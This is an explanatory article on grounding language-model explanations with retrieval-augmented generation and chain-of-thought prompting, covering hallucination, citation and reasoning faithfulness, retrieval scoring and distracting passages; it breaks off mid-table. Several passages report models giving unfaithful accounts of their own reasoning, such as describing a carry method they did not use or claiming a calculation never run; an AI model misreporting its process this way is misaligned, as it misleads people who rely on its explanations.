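# Grounding language model explanations with retrieval and chain-of-thought prompting: methods, checks and failures

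## What an explanation can be grounded in

People ask language models, which are programs that generate text, to explain things such as what a tax rule means, what a finding in a scan implies, why a bank turned down a loan, or why another program made a particular prediction. The explanations usually read well but are harder to check, so developers use two methods to give readers something to check. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches short passages from a collection of source documents and adds them to the model's input so that it writes from them. Chain-of-thought prompting gets the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. RAG ties an explanation to the retrieved passages, while chain-of-thought prompting ties it to the written reasoning.

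### Why fluent text can be false

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token given the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It learns these probabilities from a very large body of text during pretraining, and later training adjusts them so that the model follows instructions. Training stores what the model learns in its parameters, which are adjustable numbers. What the model has learned and can state without a passage in its input is therefore called its parametric knowledge.

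Nothing in that procedure looks anything up. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three popular chatbots what PGGB stands for and got three different expansions, one of them "Perfect Guard Group Buy", all wrong. Such confident, plausible falsehoods go by the name of hallucinations, and the explanation Kalai and colleagues offer is statistical. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur all through the training text, so a model learns them almost perfectly. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, and a model that met it once or never can only produce something that looks like a date. They prove a lower bound on how often this must go wrong:

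error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model generates text containing an error. The misclassification rate measures how badly the model's probabilities separate valid statements from errors in an equal mixture of the two. V and E are the sets of valid and erroneous statements. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is small because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which pretraining tends to keep low. In a simplified setting, the result implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even when the training text contains no mistakes. Later training lowers the error rate, but most popular tests reward guessing because they give no credit for "I don't know".

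A language model can answer wrongly because it lacks a fact, or because it has the fact and fails to use it. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models answer that one should walk, which would leave the car at home. In a larger test, with web search switched off, models had to decide which of two similar scientists fitted a description. Across 2,925 questions, eight model configurations had error rates from 2.50% to 37.23%, and many errors persisted even where the model gave the deciding fact correctly when asked for it alone. Hu and colleagues argue that a frequent association (short distance, so walk) outweighs the constraint that should decide the answer. Their mathematical model more or less assumes this, since it stipulates that the prompt does not shift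 the balance between the two, but the test results do not depend on that assumption.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies facts the model lacks. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the method under that name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words, used a retriever to pick a few for each question, and gave the model those passages along with the question. This is useful for explanations because an editor can correct the collection without retraining the model, and a reader can open the retrieved passages. But the model can still draw on knowledge stored in its parameters, and nothing forces it to use the passages. When no retrieved document contained the right answer, the system still answered 11.8% of questions correctly. Lewis and colleagues count this as an advantage, which it is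 for question answering. Some of those answers may have drawn on clues in the passages, but any that did not had no retrieved source behind them.

Chain-of-thought prompting affects how a model uses facts but doesn't supply new ones. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues) gives the example of a model that has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. In its chain of thought, the model writes that it needs the third side, applies Pythagoras (25 + 144 = 169, so 13 cm), and adds the sides to get 30 cm. Each line becomes part of the input from which the model predicts the next one, so a hard problem turns into several easier ones, and the answer often improves. Developers now also use reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outputs) to train reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. In the triangle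 example, a reader can check that 169 is right but can't tell from the text whether the model reached 30 by those steps.

### Sources, world and computation

An explanation may match the sources supplied with the question, the facts about the world, or the computation that produced the answer. It can easily match one without matching the others, though it is natural to expect all three.

An answer can match its source and still be wrong if the source contains a mistake. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) uses a text that gives 2001 as the year Google was founded. A model that answers 2001 does what a RAG system is meant to do but is wrong, while the correct answer, 1998, departs from the text. Citations don't remove this problem. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) points out that a wrong answer can properly cite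 a false document.

An explanation can also describe its subject correctly but misdescribe how the model reached its answer. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), by the AI developer Anthropic, examines how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The researchers found two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other determining its last digit, which combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. Any arithmetic textbook would support that description, but it does not match what the researchers saw, although their method captures only a fraction of the computation. They suggest this is because the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of doing them.

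The car wash example is the reverse case. Suppose a model recommends walking and explains that 50 metres is a short distance. If Hu and colleagues are right about the cause, the explanation accurately reports what led the model to its answer, but the advice is still bad and no source supports it. The explanation is still useful because it shows a developer where the fault is.

The term "faithfulness" is confusing because it has two meanings. Research on hallucination often uses it for adherence to the supplied text, in contrast to "factuality", which means correctness about the world. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) traces this usage. Research on explaining models uses "faithfulness" for accuracy about the model's computation. It is safer to use "support" for the relation between a claim and a passage, and to keep "faithfulness" for the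 relation between an explanation and the model's computation.

### Support, citation faithfulness and reasoning faithfulness

A claim is one statement in an explanation that a reader can check by itself. A passage supports a claim if anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the claim. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar test: a statement s passes if an ordinary reader would affirm "According to P, s", where P is the source. In the paper's example, a passage gives George Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the release date of the album *Wonderwall Music*, November 1968. The claim that Harrison was 25 when the album came out passes, although the passage does not state his age. The sentence "He was 25 years old" cannot be tested until someone specifies who "he" is and what time the sentence refers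 to.

A reader may need background knowledge to judge whether a source supports a claim. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a source that lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. To check the claim, the reader has to add the three numbers and also know that these films make up the trilogy. Their definition therefore requires support only to a chosen level of confidence, which is looser than saying a reader must accept the claim and leaves careful judges some room to differ. The definition also deliberately leaves out whether the source itself is true, which has to be checked separately.

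A citation is faithful if the model used the cited passage to produce the claim. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that names Berlin as the capital of Germany and cites a document containing that fact. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have learned it in training and then found a document to match. The second case is post-rationalisation, which means producing an answer first and attaching a citation or a reason to it afterwards. Because the output is the same in both cases, post-rationalisation is visible only when it goes wrong, for instance when the model cites a document about Berlin's night-life because it contains the word "Berlin".

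Wallat and colleagues give a formal definition with three conditions: the document is among those retrieved, it supports the claim, and it causally affected the claim. The support condition could arguably be dropped, because a model can misread a passage and write something the passage does not support. The passage still shaped the claim, and anyone tracing the mistake would want to know which passage it was.

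Reasoning faithfulness means that the stated reasoning reflects what determined the model's answer. Barez and colleagues require each step to be causally relevant, so a step doesn't count as a reason if the model could reverse it without changing the answer. They also require the chain to be complete, with no relevant cause left out. In their triangle example, they add the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the question. A model may copy 32 into its last step without mentioning where the number came from, so its chain of thought omits the cause of its answer. Their third requirement is that the reasoning be sound, but this seems separate from faithfulness, because a model can reason badly and report the bad reasoning accurately.

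A model's stated reasoning sometimes matches its internal computation. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, it wrote down the square root of 64 as an intermediate step, and Anthropic researchers found internal traces of that step. When Claude gave the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had run a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence of one.

### Plausible and faithful

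*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is the usual reference for the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness. It takes both terms from earlier work and argues for strictly separating them. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. An explanation can have either without the other. The worst case it describes is a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and takes the explanation for the program's actual grounds.

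A useful explanation is not necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because sensible-looking highlights would go with correct answers, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to measure faithfulness, because someone who could see that an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

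The distinction between plausible and faithful explanations matters more for language models because they learn from text that people wrote to convince one another. Lyu (2024), in *Faithful and Useful Explanations by Large Language Models*, finds that the models' explanations often seem convincing while misrepresenting the underlying reasoning. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue because persuasion is an incentive of the explainer rather than a property of the explanation.

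Jacovi and Goldberg doubted that anyone would ever find a perfectly faithful explanation, and called instead for measures of how faithful an explanation is. Such measures are still scarce. Researchers cannot observe a model's decision-making directly, so they use proxies, such as deleting the words an explanation names and checking whether the prediction changes. These proxies rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary between tasks and models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

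### A refused loan

An invented case brings the distinctions together. A lender's policy declines applicants whose repayments exceed 40% of income. One applicant earns 3,000 a month and repays 1,350, which is 45%. The lender also runs a scoring model with a threshold of 0.50. For this applicant the score starts from 0.61, loses 0.21 for the repayment ratio and 0.06 for short employment, and gains 0.04 for savings:

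0.61 − 0.21 − 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.38

Each of the three adjustments is a feature contribution, the amount by which one input raised or lowered the prediction. The lender refuses the loan and has a language model write to the applicant to explain why. It gives the language model the policy, the applicant's figures and the contributions.

An explanation is easiest to ground in its sources. The policy and the applicant's figures together support "Your repayments take up 45% of your income, and our limit is 40%", with one division to get the percentage. "Most lenders regard such a ratio as risky" may be true, but nothing in the input supports it. An explanation can also be grounded in the facts about the world, which the sources may get wrong. If the applicant paid off a loan last month and the file still lists it, the letter can agree with every document and be wrong about the applicant.

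Explaining the decision itself needs more care, because the policy and the score are each enough for a refusal. If the lender went by the score and the letter cites only the policy, the letter is wrong about how the refusal came about, even though every claim in it has support. Without the deduction for short employment, the total score would be 0.44, still a refusal; without the deduction for the repayment ratio, it would be 0.59. A letter that leads with employment names a real factor that did not decide the outcome, and one that lists savings as a reason for refusal is wrong, because savings raised the score. The letter also could not promise a loan to an applicant who cuts repayments to 1,200. That is exactly 40% of income, so the policy would no longer rule out a loan, but the deduction of 0.21 is for a ratio of 45%, and the model's deduction at 40% is unknown.

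An explanation can also be grounded in the computation of the language model that wrote the letter. The model may have named the repayment ratio because −0.21 was the largest deduction in its input, or because texts about refused loans usually mention debt. Since both could produce the same sentence, a counterfactual could help distinguish them by changing the input and checking whether the output changes too. One such test would swap the two deductions, so that employment lowers the score by 0.21 and the ratio lowers it by 0.06, and check whether the letter still gives debt as the reason for the low score.

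## Finding the evidence

The lender who refused the loan knew which policy applied and could give it to the language model. Most systems start with a question and a collection of thousands or millions of documents, so a program called a retriever has to choose the few passages the model will read. If the retriever misses the relevant passage, the model has to rely on its parametric knowledge or work without the information.

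### Splitting and scoring

A developer first cuts the documents into passages. Short passages are easier to match to a question and take less computation to process, but they lose the surrounding context. Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, use fairly typical settings: 300-token passages, a 50-token overlap between neighbouring passages, and the best five passages for each query. The overlap keeps a short sentence that falls on a boundary whole in one of the two passages.

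The older way to score passages is by keywords. The standard formula, BM25, dates from the 1990s and adds up a contribution from each word t of the query q that occurs in the passage p:

BM25(q, p) = Σₜ IDF(t) × f(k + 1) / (f + k(1 − b + b × length / average length))

Here f is the number of times t occurs in the passage, and IDF(t) is a weight that is high for words that few passages contain. The constant k limits the benefit of repetition, and b controls the penalty for long passages. With k at 1.2 and a passage of average length, one occurrence of a word multiplies its weight by 1, a second raises the multiplier to 1.375, and further repetition cannot raise it above 2.2. BM25 works well for names, product codes and section numbers, but a passage that uses only the word "spectacles" scores nothing for the query word "glasses".

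Embedding models handle that case better. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and its training gives texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the products, and the bottom line divides out the lengths of the vectors. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The system computes the passage vectors in advance, so it only has to embed each new question and look up the nearest passages.

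The drawback of this speed is that the model compresses each passage before anyone has asked the question. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) uses the term "lexical collapse" for the effect of fitting a text of any length into a fixed-size vector. Similarity is also only a proxy for relevance, since a passage can be about exactly the same thing as the question without answering it.

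### Merging, reranking and cutting off the list

Keyword search and embedding search miss different things, so many systems run both and merge the results. Adding the scores makes little sense, since a cosine never exceeds 1 and a BM25 score has no fixed ceiling. Reciprocal rank fusion ignores the scores and uses only each passage's position in each list:

RRF(p) = Σ 1 / (60 + rank of p in the list)

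Suppose passage A comes 1st in the keyword list and 5th in the embedding list, while passage B comes 2nd in both. A scores 1/61 + 1/65 = 0.0318, and B wins with 2/62 = 0.0323. If the constant were 0 instead of 60, A would win by 1.2 to 1.0. The two tie when the constant is 1, and B wins with anything larger. A large constant therefore favours passages that both lists rank fairly high over passages that one list ranks first.

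Next, a reranker reads the question and a passage together and scores the pair. This is more accurate than comparing two vectors but far too slow for a whole collection, so systems rerank only the top of the list. *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu et al., 2025), for instance, reranks the top 20 passages.

The next decision is how many passages to give the model. Too few may leave out the answer, and too many give the model more irrelevant text to sort through. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often the supplied text contained enough information to answer the question. On three sets of test questions, that share rose modestly when the text was extended from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens, and hardly at all from 6,000 to 10,000.

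### From passages to an answer

In the original RAG system, Lewis and colleagues combined the passages with a sum:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

Here x is the question, y is a possible answer, and z stands for each of the top passages in turn. The first factor is the probability the retriever assigns to the passage, and the second is the probability of the answer given the question and that passage. If the retriever assigns three passages probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the model gives the answer "1943" probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 when it reads them one at a time, the total is 0.54 + 0.06 + 0.01 = 0.61. The first passage accounts for 89% of that total.

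The formula also let Lewis and colleagues train the query encoder (the part that embeds questions) together with the answering model, without labelling the right passage for each question. If a passage made the correct answer more probable, training moved the question's vector towards it.

That 89% may not show which passage the answer came from, because the model might give "1943" a high probability whatever it reads. A second version of the system recomputes the sum for every token, and Lewis and colleagues used it to track how the weights changed as the model wrote about Hemingway. At the word "Sun", the weight went to a passage that mentions *The Sun Also Rises*. The weights evened out after that word, and a model given no passages could complete the title from "The Sun". So the passage seems to have led the model to mention the book, and parametric knowledge was enough to complete the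 title.

Most current systems drop the sum and paste all the passages into one prompt for a general-purpose model trained separately from the retriever. The model can then combine facts from different passages, which the per-answer sum does not allow. But the passages no longer have individual weights, their order starts to matter, and a bad passage can interfere with a good one.

Systems also differ in whether the user or the model writes the search query. In one-shot retrieval, the system searches once, using the user's question as the query. This works badly for a question like "Did the company that bought our supplier make a profit last year?", because the question doesn't include the buyer's name, which the passage about profits uses. A model that issues its own searches can find the buyer first and then search for the buyer's accounts. Some systems let the model alternate between reasoning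 and searching.

A model that plans its own searches can still miss evidence. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, built an agent around a small model that plans queries, runs keyword and embedding searches, merges the results by reciprocal rank fusion and writes a brief with citations. Each of the 63 tasks came from a real research paper, and the agent was supposed to cite the same works as the paper. All of those works were in the collection of 1,062 documents, but the agent cited only about 40% of them. Most of the loss came from the search, which found less than half of the right works. Matching a paper's reference list is a demanding standard, since a good brief could leave out some of the 18 or so entries, but the agent cited about 60% when Chaganti gave it the right papers directly.

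### Passages the search misses

Why do embeddings miss things? Part of the answer is geometric. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, consider a collection of n documents and ask how many numbers, d, each vector needs so that for every possible set of k documents there is some query that returns exactly that set. They require the right documents to beat the others by a clear margin, 2γ, and prove that

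d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n. The proof is a packing argument: queries that return different sets must have vectors at least 2γ apart, and only so many such vectors fit into a space of d dimensions. With γ at 0.1, returning any 2 of a million documents takes at least 12 dimensions, any 100 takes 425, and any 1,000 takes 3,296. Web-scale search mostly uses fewer than 1,000.

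Weller and colleagues then built a simple test called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing things a person likes, and 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes quokkas?", each with two right answers. The right answers all come from 46 of the documents, and the questions cover nearly every pair of them. The best single-vector model placed 18.9% of the right documents among its top 100, and BM25 placed 93.6%. In a version with only the 46 documents, replacing the listed items with synonyms cut BM25's score by more than 89% and one embedding model's score by 38.9%. A large language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read all 46 original documents at once and answered all 1,000 questions correctly.

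The theorem doesn't explain the LIMIT scores, though. For two correct documents out of 50,000, it requires only 9 dimensions, and the models have up to 4,096. S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* and add that 5 dimensions are enough without a margin. They attribute much of the poor performance to the unusual material, since embedding models rarely see long lists of unrelated likes in training. Weller and colleagues had considered and rejected this explanation, because training a model on similar examples raised its recall in the top 10 only to 2.8%. S and colleagues got from about 1% to about 40%, but they split the LIMIT data at random into training and test parts, while Weller and colleagues trained on items that did not appear in the test. The second design is closer to actual use, where a retriever faces new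 questions.

*Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (Wikum, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) suggests that retrieval often fails because of how queries are encoded. For each question in 20 datasets, the researchers used the answer key to search for the query vector that would best retrieve the right documents from the stored ones. Such vectors would have given recall above 95% on nearly all the datasets, whereas recall with real query encoders rarely reached 50%. Further training mostly improved results on the training questions. On one set of hard questions, the larger encoder's recall was 98% for questions it had trained on and 25% for new ones. The 95% figure is an upper bound that depends on knowing the answers, and there may be no general way to get from a question's wording to its ideal vector. Still, the results suggest that a developer whose search misses relevant documents will often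 gain more from rewriting queries or adding a second search method than from re-embedding the documents.

A retriever can instead store a vector for every token in a passage, rather than one for the whole passage, and match each query token with the closest token in the passage. One such model scored 54.8% on LIMIT. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) proves that for some collections, single vectors would have to be exponentially large to rank the right documents first, while sets of vectors can stay manageable in size.

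A missed passage is hard to notice, because the answer often reads just as well without it. The clearest sign is a search that keeps returning only one of the two documents a question needs. The system is then probably running into the geometric limit, one of the researchers behind LIMIT told the trade site VentureBeat. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) finds that off-the-shelf retrievers have blind spots for particular entities, and that simple classifiers can predict which ones. Developers can also write questions whose source passage they know and count how often the search returns it.

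### Cut and crowded passages

Splitting a document into passages can separate a rule from its exception. Suppose a lender's policy says "We decline applicants whose repayments exceed 40% of income", and the next sentence, "This does not apply to applicants with a guarantor", lands in another passage. The retriever returns only the first passage, and the model writes a rejection letter to an applicant who has a guarantor. The passage supports the letter, but the full policy contradicts it. The second passage would be little help alone because it doesn't include the rule that "this" refers to. Passages that open with "this", "he" or "the above" are a sign that the document was split in the wrong place. Splitting at section boundaries, or storing the document's title and section heading with each passage, avoids some of these problems.

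Chaganti's agent cited sources less reliably when it saw only short extracts. When it had the right papers but only 400 characters of each, an automatic judge found that the cited source supported 37% of its cited claims. With 1,500 characters of the same papers, the figure was 58%. These results come from one small model, and larger models may cope better with short extracts.

Retrieval can also miss the right passage when it is in the collection, because other passages rank above it. When S and colleagues added a million general web passages to a collection of scientific texts, recall in the top 10 fell by roughly 20% for single-vector embeddings. A larger collection contains more irrelevant passages that score high by chance. A sign of this problem is that recall falls as the collection grows.

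Even when the right passage gets through, its neighbours can do harm. Amiraz and colleagues measure how distracting an irrelevant passage is by asking a model to answer from that passage or else to output "NO-RESPONSE":

distracting effect = 1 − p(NO-RESPONSE | question, passage)

A good distractor for "When was Abraham Lincoln born?" is a passage that gives the birth date of Lincoln's son Robert. The researchers also tested passages that mention a wrong answer to deny it, or that offer one as a possibility. Passages with higher scores lowered accuracy more when placed next to the right passage.

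Better search can leave irrelevant passages that are harder for the model to spot. Among irrelevant passages, those that ranked higher were more distracting, and reranking raised the average distracting effect in the top five. This is probably because an irrelevant passage has to look a lot like an answer to get past a good reranker. Reranking is still worth using because it also moves relevant passages up.

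Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026), in *MUDDLE*, separated the damage caused by look-alike documents from the damage caused by the length of the input. They took 270 questions, each answerable from one long document, and added two or four other documents of similar length, either on the same topic or on a random one. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Model | Source alone | + 2 similar | + 2 random | + 4 similar | + 4 random |
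|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 76.3% | 73.7% | 76.7% | 70.7% | 74.8% |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 73.3% | 71.1% | 72.2% | 72.6% | 71.1% |
| grok-4.3 | 74.4% | 73.3% | 72.6% | 68.2% | 70.7% |

For gpt-5-mini, similar documents lower accuracy by 3 to 4 points more than random ones do, and the pooled difference is statistically significant. The results for the other two models are less clear, since random documents lowered accuracy more in two of their four comparisons. These models handle dozens of extra pages fairly well, losing a few points with either kind of document. Trimming similar documents from the retrieved list is worth doing, but it won't fix a system that gets a quarter of its questions wrong when given only the right document.

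### Outdated and false passages

An outdated passage is a look-alike in which everything was once true. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared such passages with false ones. A typical question asks for the minimum wage in California on 1 January 2015. One misleading passage correctly gives the figure for 2016, and another falsely gives that figure as the one for 2015, so both point to the same wrong answer. The study tested six open-weight models on 959 multiple-choice questions of this sort, with mismatched years, places or entities. It counted only the questions that a model had answered correctly without a passage.

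The true but inapplicable passage moved the models to the wrong answer in 29.3% of cases when it was the only passage, and the false passage did so in 75.4%. Adding the right passage lowered these rates to 0.9% and 21.0%. Order mattered a lot with the false passage, where the rate was 38.1% when the false passage came first and 3.9% when it came second. It makes sense that more errors remained with the false passage. Figures for 2015 and 2016 can both be right, so the model only needs to pick the year that the question names. If the passages give two different figures for 2015, at least one is wrong, and the model can't tell which from the text.

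The models had between 8 and 32 billion parameters and answered without reasoning first, so stronger systems may do better. But the test used facts that the models had already learned. People mostly use retrieval for facts that a model hasn't learned, and then the model has nothing to check a wrong passage against.

Wang and colleagues told the models to use only passages that apply to the question. With the inapplicable passages, this roughly halved the wrong answers, mainly because the models declined to answer far more often. The models also got fewer questions right when the correct passage was there. Part of the problem is that they identified only 62.4% of the inapplicable passages when asked directly whether a passage applied. But even on questions where they had identified the mismatch, they chose the wrong answer 20.3% of the time when given that passage alone.

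It is safer to filter out outdated versions before the model reads them, using a date stored with each passage. False passages are harder to catch. If two passages disagree, a developer can swap them and see whether the answer changes, which would show that it depends on their order. If the false passage is the only one retrieved, the system gives no sign of the error, and only someone with another source will notice.

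### Passages that cannot answer the question

Sometimes every retrieved passage is true, current and on topic, but none contains the answer. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give the example of a question about the "Page Not Found" error, whose code is supposedly named after a room 404 that held a database of error messages. The question asks which famous laboratory the room was in. A passage that explains what a 404 error is and what causes it is highly relevant but doesn't help answer the question, while one that places the room at CERN is enough to answer it.

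Joren and colleagues define a context, meaning all the text supplied with a question, as sufficient if some answer is plausible given the information in it. The definition doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, so a system can apply it in use, and a context can be sufficient even if it is false. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for answering which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend makes it sufficient.

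The researchers had a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, label contexts as sufficient or not. It agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. They then used it to sort about 1,450 questions from three datasets by whether their context was sufficient, and checked whether several models answered correctly, answered wrongly or declined to answer. In one dataset, over half of the questions came with insufficient context.

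The models declined fewer questions when they were given passages. The share declined fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o, and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Some of this drop is what retrieval is meant to produce, since many of the passages contained the answer. More worryingly, Gemma, a smaller model, gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions without passages and to 66.1% when the passages were insufficient. Questions with insufficient passages are probably harder than average, which may explain some of the rise, but hardly all of it. These are 2024 models. More recently, *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (Wang, Ma and Kumar, 2025) also found that a model with too little information often answers wrongly instead of declining, and that this was a major source of its errors.

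Refusing to answer whenever the context is insufficient would discard many correct answers. The leading models in the study correctly answered 35% to 62% of such questions. Some were yes-or-no questions, where a guess has an even chance of being right. In others, the passages gave one link and the model supplied the rest from memory. The model could answer many of the questions from memory alone. Such answers are acceptable when only correctness matters, but they leave an explanation without a source.

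Joren and colleagues combined a label for whether the retrieved text is sufficient to answer the question with the model's own estimate of its confidence, in a small statistical model that predicts when an answer will be wrong. The system declines to answer when the predicted risk of error is above a chosen level. This raised the share of given answers that were correct by up to 10%, depending on the model and the dataset, but in one case it didn't help. Training models to write "I don't know" worked less well, and those models still gave wrong answers more often than they declined.

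A single label for the whole context is also rather coarse for explanations, which usually make several claims. The lender's policy is sufficient for the repayment limit but doesn't cover how the scoring model weighs employment. Elchafei and colleagues split each question into smaller ones and check the evidence for each separately, which shows where it is missing. In their medical test, the search found nothing relevant for 7.0% of the smaller questions, and the models overrode relevant passages for 28.4%.

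## Reasoning step by step over the evidence

Some questions can't be answered from a single passage. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2022) give the example "In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured?" in *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions*. Lost Gravity is a roller coaster whose Wikipedia page doesn't mention the country. A model has to find out that a company called Mack Rides made it, and then that Mack Rides is in Germany. A chain of thought can help the model connect the two facts and can also supply the words for the second search.

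### Why written steps help

A language model produces each token by passing its input through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can only build on the results of the layers below it. If a calculation needs more consecutive operations than these layers allow, the model can't finish it in one pass. Writing down an intermediate result gets around this limit because the result becomes part of the input. The next pass then starts at the bottom layer with some of the work already done, and a chain of 200 tokens gives the model 200 passes.

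*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that writing out intermediate steps expands what models with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve. Without a chain of thought, these models can only solve problems in the class AC⁰, which roughly contains what logic circuits of a fixed depth can compute. Determining whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s is a well-known problem outside AC⁰. With T written steps, the same kind of model can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve, however deep the circuit. To solve the odd-or-even problem, the model can write after each digit whether the count of 1s so far is odd or even. The number of steps has to grow with the problem, though. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) compares each written token to a stored state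 that the model updates, and this method needs one update per digit.

These proofs show what a model could compute with the right parameters, but training may not find them. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, tested three ordinary models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each model answered every question twice, first with room for a chain of thought and then with a limit, usually 32 tokens, that forced it to answer immediately. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems taking 2 to 8 steps, the largest model got 39.9% right without written steps and 93.8% with them. Accuracy fell as problems needed more steps when the steps weren't written out, but stayed roughly level when they were, as expected if the number of passes limits accuracy. On multiple-choice questions about general knowledge and school science, the three models gained between 0 and 4.6 points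 from written steps. Kurtulush warns that the models may have seen some of those questions in training, so the small gain doesn't prove that such questions need no steps.

### When to ask for steps

Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting in 2022. They put a few worked solutions in the prompt, and the model continued in the same way. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out the drawback that the user has to write new examples for each kind of task. Kojima and colleagues, also in 2022, removed the need to write examples by adding a single sentence to the prompt, "Let's think step by step".

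Chain-of-thought prompting became popular for many kinds of tasks, but it mainly helps with symbolic tasks, maths and logic. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, collected 1,218 comparisons of results with and without it from 110 papers. It raised scores by an average of 14.2 points for symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 for maths and 6.9 for logic. For everything else, average scores were 56.8 with it and 56.1 without. In their own tests on MMLU, a broad exam, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output.

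They also found no overall gain on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several facts, like the one about the roller coaster. One likely reason is that joining two or three facts takes few consecutive operations, so a model that has the facts can often do it in one pass. Written steps may still be useful in an explanation because they give a reader separate claims to check.

Many newer models write out steps without being prompted to, and worked examples can then lower their accuracy. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested Mathstral, a small model specialised for maths, on GSM8K. It got 83.8% right given only the problem, at most 74.2% with worked examples from the dataset added, and 86.1% with "Let's think step by step". That sentence helped Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model, much more, raising its score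 from 67.3% to 81.4%. Without the sentence, Llama began its response to a problem about mixing drinks with a wrong answer, 16 litres. It then calculated the right one, 15, but kept going until it came back to 16. Steps written after an answer can't improve that answer, and here they became post-rationalisation.

Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt makes little difference for large reasoning models. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) found that it raised GPT-5.2's score from 90.8% to 91.5% on trivia questions and from 90.4% to 91.6% on competition maths. Three smaller reasoning models did slightly worse on the maths with the added instruction.

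OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5*, a guide for developers, advises against step-by-step instructions unless the exact path matters. It also warns that a higher setting for reasoning effort can lead to unnecessary searches. The path sometimes matters in explanations, such as when a lender must check for a guarantor before applying the 40% limit. Developers should also check that a reasoning prompt doesn't break the output format. In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026), asking for reasoning sharply cut the share of valid JSON (a format that other programs can read) for 11 of 13 models on the hardest tasks. One model's share fell from 70.4% to 7.3%.

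### Combining reasoning with search

ReAct alternates between thoughts and searches. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, gave a model a few worked examples and three actions. "Search" returns the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, "lookup" finds the next sentence on that page containing a given string, and "finish" gives the answer. On the roller coaster question, a run might look like this:

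| Thought | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
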